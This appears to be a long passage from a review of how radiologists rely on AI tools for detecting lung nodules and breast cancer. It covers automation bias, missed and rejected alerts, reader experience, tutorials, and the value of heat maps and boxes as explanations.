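The table gives the readers' area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a random X-ray with cancer as more suspicious than a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct on easy X-rays | 100% | 95% |
| AI correct on intermediate X-rays | 85% | 45% |
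| AI correct on difficult X-rays | 39% | 28% |
| Readers' AUC, without AI and then with it | 0.77, 0.82 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Readers changed their diagnosis to follow the AI | 224/334 = 67% | 229/386 = 59% |

Readers using the better model found 63% of the cancers instead of 53%, and their specificity rose from 88% to 94%. Neither figure improved with the weaker model.

Readers followed the better model only eight percentage points more often, although its accuracy on intermediate X-rays was 40 points higher. They could apparently recognise some bad suggestions from the image, but they still changed their answers to follow the weaker model in 59% of the cases counted. Many of these changes would have been corrections, so the 59% is not a rate of automation bias.

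RSNA describes one radiologist whose reading improved after seeing the AI's output and another whose reading got worse. The first, with 16 years of experience, initially called an X-ray normal, then correctly marked a 6.8 cm cancer overlapping the diaphragm after the better model flagged it. The second, with 17 years of experience, correctly marked a 3 cm cancer in the right upper lobe, then withdrew the diagnosis when the weaker model classified the X-ray as normal.

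Chang Min Park, who led the study, concluded that AI helps only if it performs at least as well as the reader. Two models are too few to establish that rule. A weaker tool can still help if it finds lesions the reader tends to miss, as long as it doesn't also lead the reader to abandon correct findings. One of the researchers worked for Lunit, a Korean company that sells X-ray software.

### When the tool fails to mark a cancer

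Wrong alerts and missing alerts both caused errors in Bernstein's experiment, but only missing alerts seem to have done much harm in a mammography experiment published in July 2026. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. They also looked at these images less often and for less time.

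The readers handled wrong alerts much better. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that they maintained good specificity even though they spent less time looking.

An older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, summarised by Bernstein and colleagues, gave a similar result for missing alerts. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of readers using it said cancer was present, compared with 46% of a separate group reading without it. In all three experiments, readers found fewer cancers when the software had missed them.

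This supports the concern about blind spots near the hilum, although none of the experiments tested that region. It may also explain why radiologists overestimate how well they use a tool, since they seldom learn of the cancers that they and the tool both missed.

Taib's team recommended that vendors set their tools to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false positives. They also warned that extra prompts lengthen reading time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. There is evidence that CT readers do not dismiss every unhelpful alert. In four of the five studies with usable figures in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of CT nodule detection, readers reported more false positives per scan with AI.

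The screening review *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* includes a study of malignant nodules in which concurrent AI raised sensitivity by 15 percentage points and lowered specificity by 6. If 10 of 1,000 people screened had cancer, radiologists using the AI would find about 1.5 more cancers and raise about 59 more false alarms. Many of these false alarms would be on real but harmless nodules, so they do not show that radiologists mistook vessels for nodules.

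### Correct alerts that radiologists reject

Radiologists can also trust a tool too little, and the clearest evidence comes from mammography. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues studied 54,991 Swedish women whose mammograms were read independently by two radiologists and Lunit's AI. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

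| Flagged by | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The discussion panel recalled women three times as often when only a radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had. Yet the AI-only flags led to about twice as many cancer diagnoses, from fewer recalls.

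The percentages in the last column depend on whom the panel chose to recall as well as on the quality of the flags. If the panel recalled only the women with the most convincing AI flags, the PPV would be high even if most of the other AI flags were worthless. The gap is still large. Among women flagged by one radiologist, the panel recalled about 29 for every cancer. At that rate, 19 cancers would correspond to about 555 recalls, so the panel could have recalled another 469 women from the AI-only group, found no more cancers, and still matched the PPV of the radiologists' flags.

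Mistrust is one explanation. Another, which Dembrower's team acknowledged in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, is that the AI flagged mammograms with signs that were less obvious to people. The team planned to check whether women who were not recalled later developed cancer, which is the only way to learn how many of the rejected flags were right. They also warned that the results don't apply directly to settings where one radiologist reads alone, as often happens with chest scans.

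In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays from a British trial, all requested by family doctors and other primary care staff. Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 558 of the patients.

| AI result | Radiology report | Cancers | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
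| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

Readers reported 86 of the cancer patients' X-rays as normal, and the AI had classified 53 of those as abnormal. Some of these patients might have been diagnosed earlier if the reader had followed the AI. But the AI may have marked something other than the cancer, and the figures do not show whether the reader examined the alert before rejecting it.

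Readers also had reason to doubt the alerts. On the 28,261 X-rays where the AI and the report disagreed about something, review supported only 1,306 of 7,089 nodule alerts (18%) and 186 of 3,183 alerts for an enlarged hilum (6%). The AI also missed 169 of the 355 enlarged hila in this group. Hilum alerts were therefore usually wrong, and the absence of one gave readers little reassurance. These percentages come from disputed X-rays, so they don't describe the tool's performance on all patients.

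Radiologists can trust a tool too much on some images and too little on others. In the mammography pilot *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, the AI was right on 73% of decisions and the radiologists on 64%, so they would have scored better by copying it. They were right 78% of the time when the AI was right, but only 28% when it was wrong. Out of 100 decisions, they were wrong despite a correct suggestion on about 16 (0.73 × 22) and right despite a wrong one on about 8 (0.27 × 28). Some of the fall to 28% is probably due to difficult images that the radiologists would also have misread alone.

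*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues in which professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and AI did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also ignored that their own evidence and the AI's were related, as happens when radiologist and tool tend to miss the same lesions.

### Does experience protect?

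Experience seems to protect radiologists somewhat from wrong AI suggestions, but much less than one might hope. In the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a breast image is, after seeing suggestions from an imaginary AI. The suggestions were right on the first 10 images and wrong on 12 of the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of correct ratings at each level of experience.

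| Readers | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The drop between the two columns overstates the harm because it compares wrong AI suggestions with correct ones, rather than with no AI. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that experts were as susceptible as beginners when the AI wrongly made an image seem less suspicious. Taib's readers also had long experience, but still missed many more cancers when the AI gave no warning. Experience may therefore protect radiologists better from a wrong alert than from a missing one.

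Other experiments show a similar but smaller advantage:

- In a breast-imaging experiment that AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers, junior readers showed automation bias on 41.7% of the manipulated cases and the most experienced readers on 30.0%.
- In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback in radiography lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for all participants.

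Two chest X-ray experiments had conflicting results. Lee and colleagues found no significant association between readers' characteristics and their accuracy with AI. The characteristics tested included expertise, previous use of AI and attitudes towards it, according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*. The experiment had only 30 readers, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and it measured accuracy with AI in general, not resistance to wrong suggestions.

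Belde, Kapaj and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, did find a difference between novices and experts. They tracked the eyes of six trainees and six expert chest radiologists reading 50 X-rays before, during and after using AI. They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid and recorded the order in which the reader looked at the squares. To compare two sequences, they counted the squares they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other, and adjusted for length. For example, changing A-B-C-D into A-C-D takes one removal, so the distance is 1/4 = 0.25.

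The trainees' viewing became less systematic with AI and stayed that way afterwards, while the experts' viewing did not change significantly. This fits the worry that trainees who always use AI may not develop a thorough search of their own. But Belde and colleagues measured eye movements, not missed cancers, and an irregular search can still find every lesion.

Less experienced doctors may also benefit most when the tool is right. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese experiment in which the most junior readers improved most. In the paper's own results, however, AI also greatly improved emergency medicine specialists' performance on subtle cases of pneumothorax, or air between the lung and the chest wall. Giving AI only to junior doctors would therefore lose that benefit, and it would be unsafe to assume that senior doctors are immune to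 its errors.

### Laboratory conditions and hospital work

Half of the X-rays in Bernstein's and Lee's experiments showed cancer, compared with 0.6% in the British trial. This difference changes how much someone reading X-rays should trust the same tool. The table applies the sensitivity and specificity of Bernstein's imaginary AI to both settings.

| | 50% have cancer | 0.6% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
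| "Abnormal" labels that are right | 84% | 3% |
| "Normal" labels that hide a cancer | 10% | 0.07% |

Radiologists in a hospital therefore have far more reason to doubt an alert than those in the experiment did, so Bernstein's figures for false positives probably overstate how often radiologists accept wrong alerts in practice.

Experiments may understate how often wrong AI output leads radiologists to miss cancers. Almost every normal AI result in a hospital is correct, so radiologists have few chances to learn that some are wrong. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that when abnormalities are rare, readers miss a larger share of them. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* quotes Trafton Drew and colleagues' criticism that researchers usually test detection software on sets with many cancers, although hospitals use it where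 cancers are uncommon.

An experiment in Munich used a more realistic mix of patients. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes how five radiologists with one to six years of experience read the X-rays of 1,200 consecutive patients, once without AI and once with each of four commercial tools. None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. For nodules, several combinations of radiologist and tool were less accurate because of extra false positives. Four of the five radiologists still felt more confident with AI.

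Wrong alerts evidently still influence readers when most patients are not selected for having cancer. The size of the problem in Munich is uncertain, though, because the reference standard was the final clinical report, supplemented by CT where available. If the report omitted a real nodule and no CT showed it, a correct AI-assisted finding would have counted as a false positive.

Readers in Bernstein's experiment also had only one frontal view and no patient history, so they had fewer ways to check an alert than they would at work. None of the planted-error experiments described here used chest CT, so they cannot show how often radiologists accept a wrong nodule alert when they can scroll through the slices and look at earlier scans.

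Work pressure could reduce that advantage. In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts relied more on AI advice when time was short. The radiologists in Bernstein's study often took part on days set aside for research or administration, so they were probably less tired than on a clinical shift. They also knew that their decisions would not affect patients. At work, they might accept more alerts for fear of missing a cancer, or dismiss more to avoid unnecessary scans.

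Some of the harm from wrong advice may have little to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy under either label. A colleague's mistaken opinion might therefore mislead a radiologist in a similar way, although a nodule mark comes without the explanation a colleague can give.

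The experiments also gave readers little chance to learn how a tool tends to perform. Bernstein's radiologists thought they were using a different program in each AI session, so they had no reason to apply what they learned about one to the next. Dratsch's readers saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones, which encouraged trust. Hospital radiologists may use the same tool for years, which could help them recognise its usual false positives. But *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* suggests that long use could also turn early mistrust into excessive reliance.

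To test selective reliance directly, researchers would need to give readers a tool that is reliable in the outer lung but weak near the hilum, let them use it for months with feedback on its errors, and then compare their decisions in the two regions. The readers in these experiments had no such chance to learn, so their failures do not prove that the Veye consultant's knowledge of the hilum was useless.

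## Whether training, stated limits and explanations improve reliance

A radiologist who learns about a tool only by using it may need years to find out how well it works near the hilum. The hospital or manufacturer could teach some of this sooner by stating the tool's limits, showing examples of its mistakes, or attaching an explanation to each result. Studies of these methods have more often measured understanding, trust and confidence than whether radiologists made better decisions.

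### A tutorial before the first scan

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, 2024) tested tutorials for an AI tool that finds lung nodules on CT and classifies them as benign or malignant. The 20 participants came from seven Dutch hospitals, and all but three were fully trained specialists. Each first worked through three scans that showed the tool's strengths and common failures, including false positives and missed nodules. Only half also answered four questions about the tool and got feedback on their answers.

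Each participant then read seven more scans in a realistic copy of a hospital viewing system. They reported the nodules, estimated the probability of cancer and recommended a follow-up. The tool's marks, classifications and confidence levels appeared only after that, and participants could then revise their answers. For half of the participants, the screen also listed each nodule's diameter, density, margin and location as an explanation.

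The researchers measured understanding with 11 questions about what the tool could do. The average score rose from 5.7 before the tutorial to 8.6 after it. The extra quiz made no clear difference, although a study this small could detect only a large effect. Reading seven scans with the tool did not raise the score further, which supports telling users about a tool's limits instead of leaving users to discover them. The study did not test whether participants still remembered the limits months later.

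Participants' understanding improved, but their trust did not change significantly after the tutorial. Trust was measured by their average rating of 12 statements such as "This model is trustworthy". It fell during the reading session, but only among those who saw explanations. Some of these participants had noticed that the tool gave different predictions for nodules with similar listed features.

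Ewals suggests that this loss of trust may have been appropriate, since the model could be inconsistent. The explanations also contributed to it. Unknown to the participants, two radiologists had written the feature lists by hand, so the lists did not show what the model had based its predictions on.

### Small changes and a large rise in confidence

The 20 participants made 140 assessments in total. The table shows how often they changed something after seeing the tool's output.

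| | Assessment changed | Most common change | Confidence rose | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodules | 27 | More nodules (23) | 75 | 7 |
| Probability of cancer | 32 | Higher probability (24) | 42 | 8 |
| Follow-up advice | 12 | Earlier follow-up (8) | 22 | 6 |

Participants often kept their own nodule count when the tool's findings differed from theirs. They and the tool had found exactly the same nodules in only 26 of the 140 assessments. In the other 114, participants changed their count at most 27 times, so they kept it at least 87 times. The tool had made false marks on four of the seven scans, but the study does not show how often participants were right to keep their count, because the researchers did not check changes to the counts against a reference standard.

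Participants gave the correct follow-up advice in 94 assessments without the tool and in 100 with it, an increase from 67% to 71%. Seven changes in advice corrected a mistake and one introduced a mistake. But all the patients had lung cancer, so a tool that prompted earlier follow-up was likely to look useful. In a clinic where most nodules are harmless, earlier follow-up would lead to more unnecessary scans.

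Radiologists' confidence rose far more often than the advice improved. Ewals suggests that radiologists feel safer with the tool because it provides an extra check, even when they disagree with it. For lesions near the hilum, that feeling is justified only if the tool can detect them.

Every participant received a tutorial, so the study cannot show whether tutorials improve decisions. But it found that a short introduction can correct users' expectations, which might have helped in Brisbane, where some staff had to figure out the tool on their own.

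### Limits that users can understand

The participants wanted the tutorial to include more about how the developers had trained and tested the model. They also found its predictive values hard to interpret, and the confidence labels probably made this worse. The screen could show "high confidence" beside a malignant classification that was right only 38% of the time, and "low confidence" beside a benign classification that was right 94% of the time. A radiologist who looked only at the labels could trust the less reliable result more.

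*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) describes non-binding principles that American, Canadian and British regulators published in 2024. Under these principles, developers should tell users a device's intended use, performance and limitations. The European Union's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to include such information in their instructions, but a recent amendment postponed this requirement for medical devices until August 2028. None of the rules that Durak and colleagues describe calls for separate results for each region of the chest.

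### Learning from a tool's mistakes

Examples can show radiologists what an error looks like on an image. In their pictorial review of Welsh chest X-rays, Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues show the AI tool's marks alongside later scans or a consultant's second opinion. The tool marked a nipple shadow as a possible nodule on two X-rays. On another, it marked the edge of a shoulder blade that overlapped the lung. Radiographers try to prevent this overlap by positioning the patient carefully.

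A radiologist who saw only these examples might decide to ignore every alert over a shoulder blade, which would be unsafe. In another case, the tool marked a spot behind the shoulder blade and ribs of an 85-year-old man whose X-ray a radiologist had reported as normal. Six months later, the shoulder blade no longer covered the area, the nodule was easier to see, and a CT led to a diagnosis of stage 3b cancer.

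The review also includes a 71-year-old woman whose X-ray was repeated because the first had cut off the bottom of her lungs. The tool marked nothing on the first image and a possible nodule on the second. Ten months later, a CT showed a stage IV cancer at her right hilum. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues suggest that differences in exposure, coverage or zoom could explain the change. The absence of an alert on one image is therefore weak evidence that the lungs are clear.

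Nearly all the tool errors in the review are false positives. A hospital that wants to teach staff about blind spots would also have to find and add cancers that the tool missed. Examples also don't show how common an error is, because three misses at the hilum could come from a tool that finds 95% of hilar lesions or from one that finds 40%.

Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues argue that radiologists who expect false positives and false negatives will be less influenced by them. They cite Bernstein's experiment in support, but it did not test training. None of the studies cited here compared the decisions of radiologists who had seen a tool's failures with those of radiologists who had not.

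### What a heat map shows

Durak and colleagues describe the heat map, or saliency map, as the most widely used kind of explanation in radiology. It colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the software's result.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, set out the arithmetic for one common type of neural network. The network divides the image into a coarse grid and gives each square a value M for how strongly it supports a finding such as a nodule. The score for the whole image is the average of these values plus a constant, b:

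score = b + (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_N) / N.

The heat map displays the positive values of M. In an invented image with four squares, the values are 9, 2, 1 and 0, and b is −1, so the score is −1 + 12/4 = 2. If the operating threshold is 1.5, the software flags the image, and the first square has the strongest colour.

The map therefore shows where the evidence is, but it uses the same values as the score, so a radiologist who takes it as independent confirmation of the alert counts the same evidence twice.

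### Heat maps for 113 radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested whether heat maps help. They asked 113 radiologists in the United States to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one. They all saw an AI score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. The AI missed two of the seven lesions and wrongly flagged three of the 43 clear images.

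| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a lesion judged correctly | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Clear X-rays judged correctly | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| Average of these two figures | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI results followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI results overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heat maps reduced false alarms but did not help radiologists find more lesions. The average radiologist wrongly reported a lesion on about 14 of the 43 clear images without heat maps and about 10 with them. Most of these false alarms were the radiologists' own, since the AI had raised only three. The heat maps probably worked mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept the AI's correct "no lesion" results.

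Senoner and colleagues conclude that heat maps help experts follow correct AI results and overrule wrong ones. The second claim is true of the factory workers who inspected circuit boards in a parallel experiment. They overruled 96.9% of wrong results with heat maps and 86.4% without.

Among the radiologists, the difference was reversed. It could be due to chance, because the AI was wrong on only five X-rays and the paper reports no significance test for this comparison. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that heat maps help radiologists avoid being swayed by a wrong AI result.

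The radiologists spent only about 10 seconds on each image, so the results may not apply to more careful reading. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the score itself was useful.

### Boxes and comparison images

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment that compared two kinds of explanation. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 internal medicine or emergency physicians. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from an imaginary AI assistant, which was right on six and wrong on two. Some saw a box around the area that supposedly supported the advice, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

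| | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with a comparison X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The box worked better when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, participants were right only about a quarter of the time with either explanation, and the small difference between the two could be due to chance. Participants also agreed more quickly with both correct and incorrect advice when they saw a box.

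How much a box helps overall depends on how often the advice is right. Participants did 7.5 percentage points better with the box than with the other explanation when the advice was correct, and 2.5 points worse when it was wrong. If p is the share of correct advice, the two effects cancel out when 7.5p = 2.5(1 − p), or p = 25%. A nodule tool can have a PPV that low, as one did in the Japanese screening test. The break-even point is very uncertain, though, because the true drop when the advice is wrong could be zero or well above 2.5 points. The participants were also diagnosing whole X-rays rather than judging nodule alerts.

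The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it cannot show that adding a box to the advice is better than giving the advice alone. Most participants were still in training. Experts drew the boxes to imitate a good tool, and boxes from real software may be less accurate.

### Why a wrong explanation can be persuasive

A box saves the radiologist from searching the image, but it can also lead them to ask only whether something is at the marked spot. Even a wrong alert usually marks something, such as a vessel or a nipple. In Bernstein's experiment, radiologists recommended a CT for most of the wrongly flagged X-rays even when they were shown a box.

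On CT, a box around the suspected nodule speeds up checking if the radiologist starts scrolling through the slices from there. A radiologist who agrees as soon as the spot looks round also saves time, but skips the scrolling that would have exposed an error.

Durak and colleagues distinguish a plausible explanation, which highlights what a clinician would expect, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model used. A heat map over a lesion can be plausible without being faithful, and a radiologist cannot tell the difference by looking. They cite an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which several methods still produced similar heat maps after the researchers randomised the model's learned values.

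Chapagai and colleagues ran the same kind of test, and their maps did change, which showed that the maps depended on what the model had learned. But the maps were still poor at revealing errors. The researchers measured how concentrated the heat was in the chest by dividing the chest's share of the heat by its share of the image. If the chest fills 60% of an image and contains 96% of the heat, the ratio is 1.6. For one of their two networks, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong alerts.

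They then calculated how often a correct alert had a higher ratio than a wrong one, where 50% is chance, and did the same for the distance between the network's score and its operating threshold. The alerts covered 12 kinds of finding, including nodules and masses.

| Where the X-rays came from | Heat concentrated in the chest | Distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital that supplied the training images | 48.4% | 64.6% |
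| Stanford | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi | 61.8% | 68.5% |

At all three sites, the score's distance from the threshold was a better guide to wrong alerts than the heat map, though still a modest one. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the alerts were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest scores relative to the threshold lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heat lowered it to 50.3%. A clearly displayed score might help radiologists more than a heat map, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test either on readers. Their heat-map measure is also coarse, because a hot spot on a harmless vessel still lies inside the chest.

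*Fool Me Once?* (2024) found in an experiment that explanations improved people's performance when their quality matched that of the AI result, and harmed it when a correct result came with an inaccurate explanation. This suggests that a visibly poor explanation could help a radiologist recognize a wrong alert, but the networks of Chapagai and colleagues seldom produced visibly poor explanations when they were wrong.

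Explanations can still expose particular errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used one type of explanation to catch the tool's mistakes on individual lesions, but it did not show how the tool had staged the cancer. Another type, closer to clinical reasoning, inspired the most trust but took more mental effort to use.

The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* covers seven imaging studies, four of which linked explanations to greater trust. Greater trust is not a sign of better decisions, however, because a radiologist who trusts a tool more will accept more of its correct alerts and probably more of its wrong ones.

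### Why missed lesions have no heat map

A heat map shows the evidence for a finding, so it cannot highlight a lesion for which the software found no evidence. For example, a CT nodule detector that excludes the inside of the airways never scores an endobronchial tumour, so the heat map does not mark it.

In other cases, the software finds some evidence but not enough to show an alert. If the strongest square in the four-square example had a value of 5 instead of 9, the score would be −1 + 8/4 = 1. This is below the threshold of 1.5, so a tool that displays heat maps only with its alerts would show nothing, even though that square still has the highest value. Chapagai and colleagues found signs of such near misses, as missed findings tended to have more concentrated evidence than images that were correctly left unflagged.

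A tool could also display this weaker evidence, but it would then highlight more normal structures, much as it would with a lower threshold. The score already identifies most near misses, so the map would add little.

### Which errors each method could reduce

| | Accepting a wrong alert | Rejecting a correct alert | Missing a lesion that has no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated limits** | May help if they describe common false positives | May help if they show where the tool is strong | May help if they name the weak regions |
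| **Examples of mistakes** | May help radiologists recognise similar structures | May make this worse if radiologists dismiss every similar alert | May help if the examples include misses |
| **Boxes and heat maps** | No clear benefit, and possible harm | Probably help | Little or no help |

The entries for stated limits and examples are based mostly on reasoning. The Dutch tutorials combined the two and improved understanding, but nobody measured their separate effects on these errors. The evidence on boxes and heat maps is more direct, but it comes from chest X-rays. On CT, where radiologists can check an alert more thoroughly, a box may do less harm.

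To reduce misses near the hilum, a hospital would therefore do better to start by telling radiologists the tool's limits and showing them examples of missed lesions than by giving them heat maps.

### A map of sensitivity by region

A chest diagram showing a tool's sensitivity in each region would be the most specific way to state its limits. None of the studies cited here tested whether giving users such a diagram helped them find more lesions.

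The data for a rough version already exist for some tools. The table shows figures from a test of VUNO's X-ray tool by You et al., with approximate 95% ranges added.

| Region | Nodules in the test | Sensitivity | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer lung | 107 | 83% | 76–90% |
| Apices | 33 | 88% | 77–99% |
| Beside the mediastinum | 59 | 53% | 40–65% |
| Behind the diaphragm | 17 | 59% | 35–82% |

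The weakness beside the mediastinum is clear, but the figure for the area behind the diaphragm is too uncertain to be much use. Dividing the central strip further, for instance into the hila and the area behind the heart, would leave even fewer nodules in each part. A map that showed only the percentages could make users overconfident.

Even an accurate map might not improve reading. Radiologists could look at it once and forget it, or search less carefully wherever it shows high sensitivity. A short instruction to check the hila and central airways before opening the tool's output might work as well, and the hospital could give it without knowing the exact sensitivity. A trial could compare the map with this instruction and with the overall sensitivity figure that manufacturers usually publish. Like the experiment on awareness described earlier, it would need roughly 200 central lesions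 in each group.
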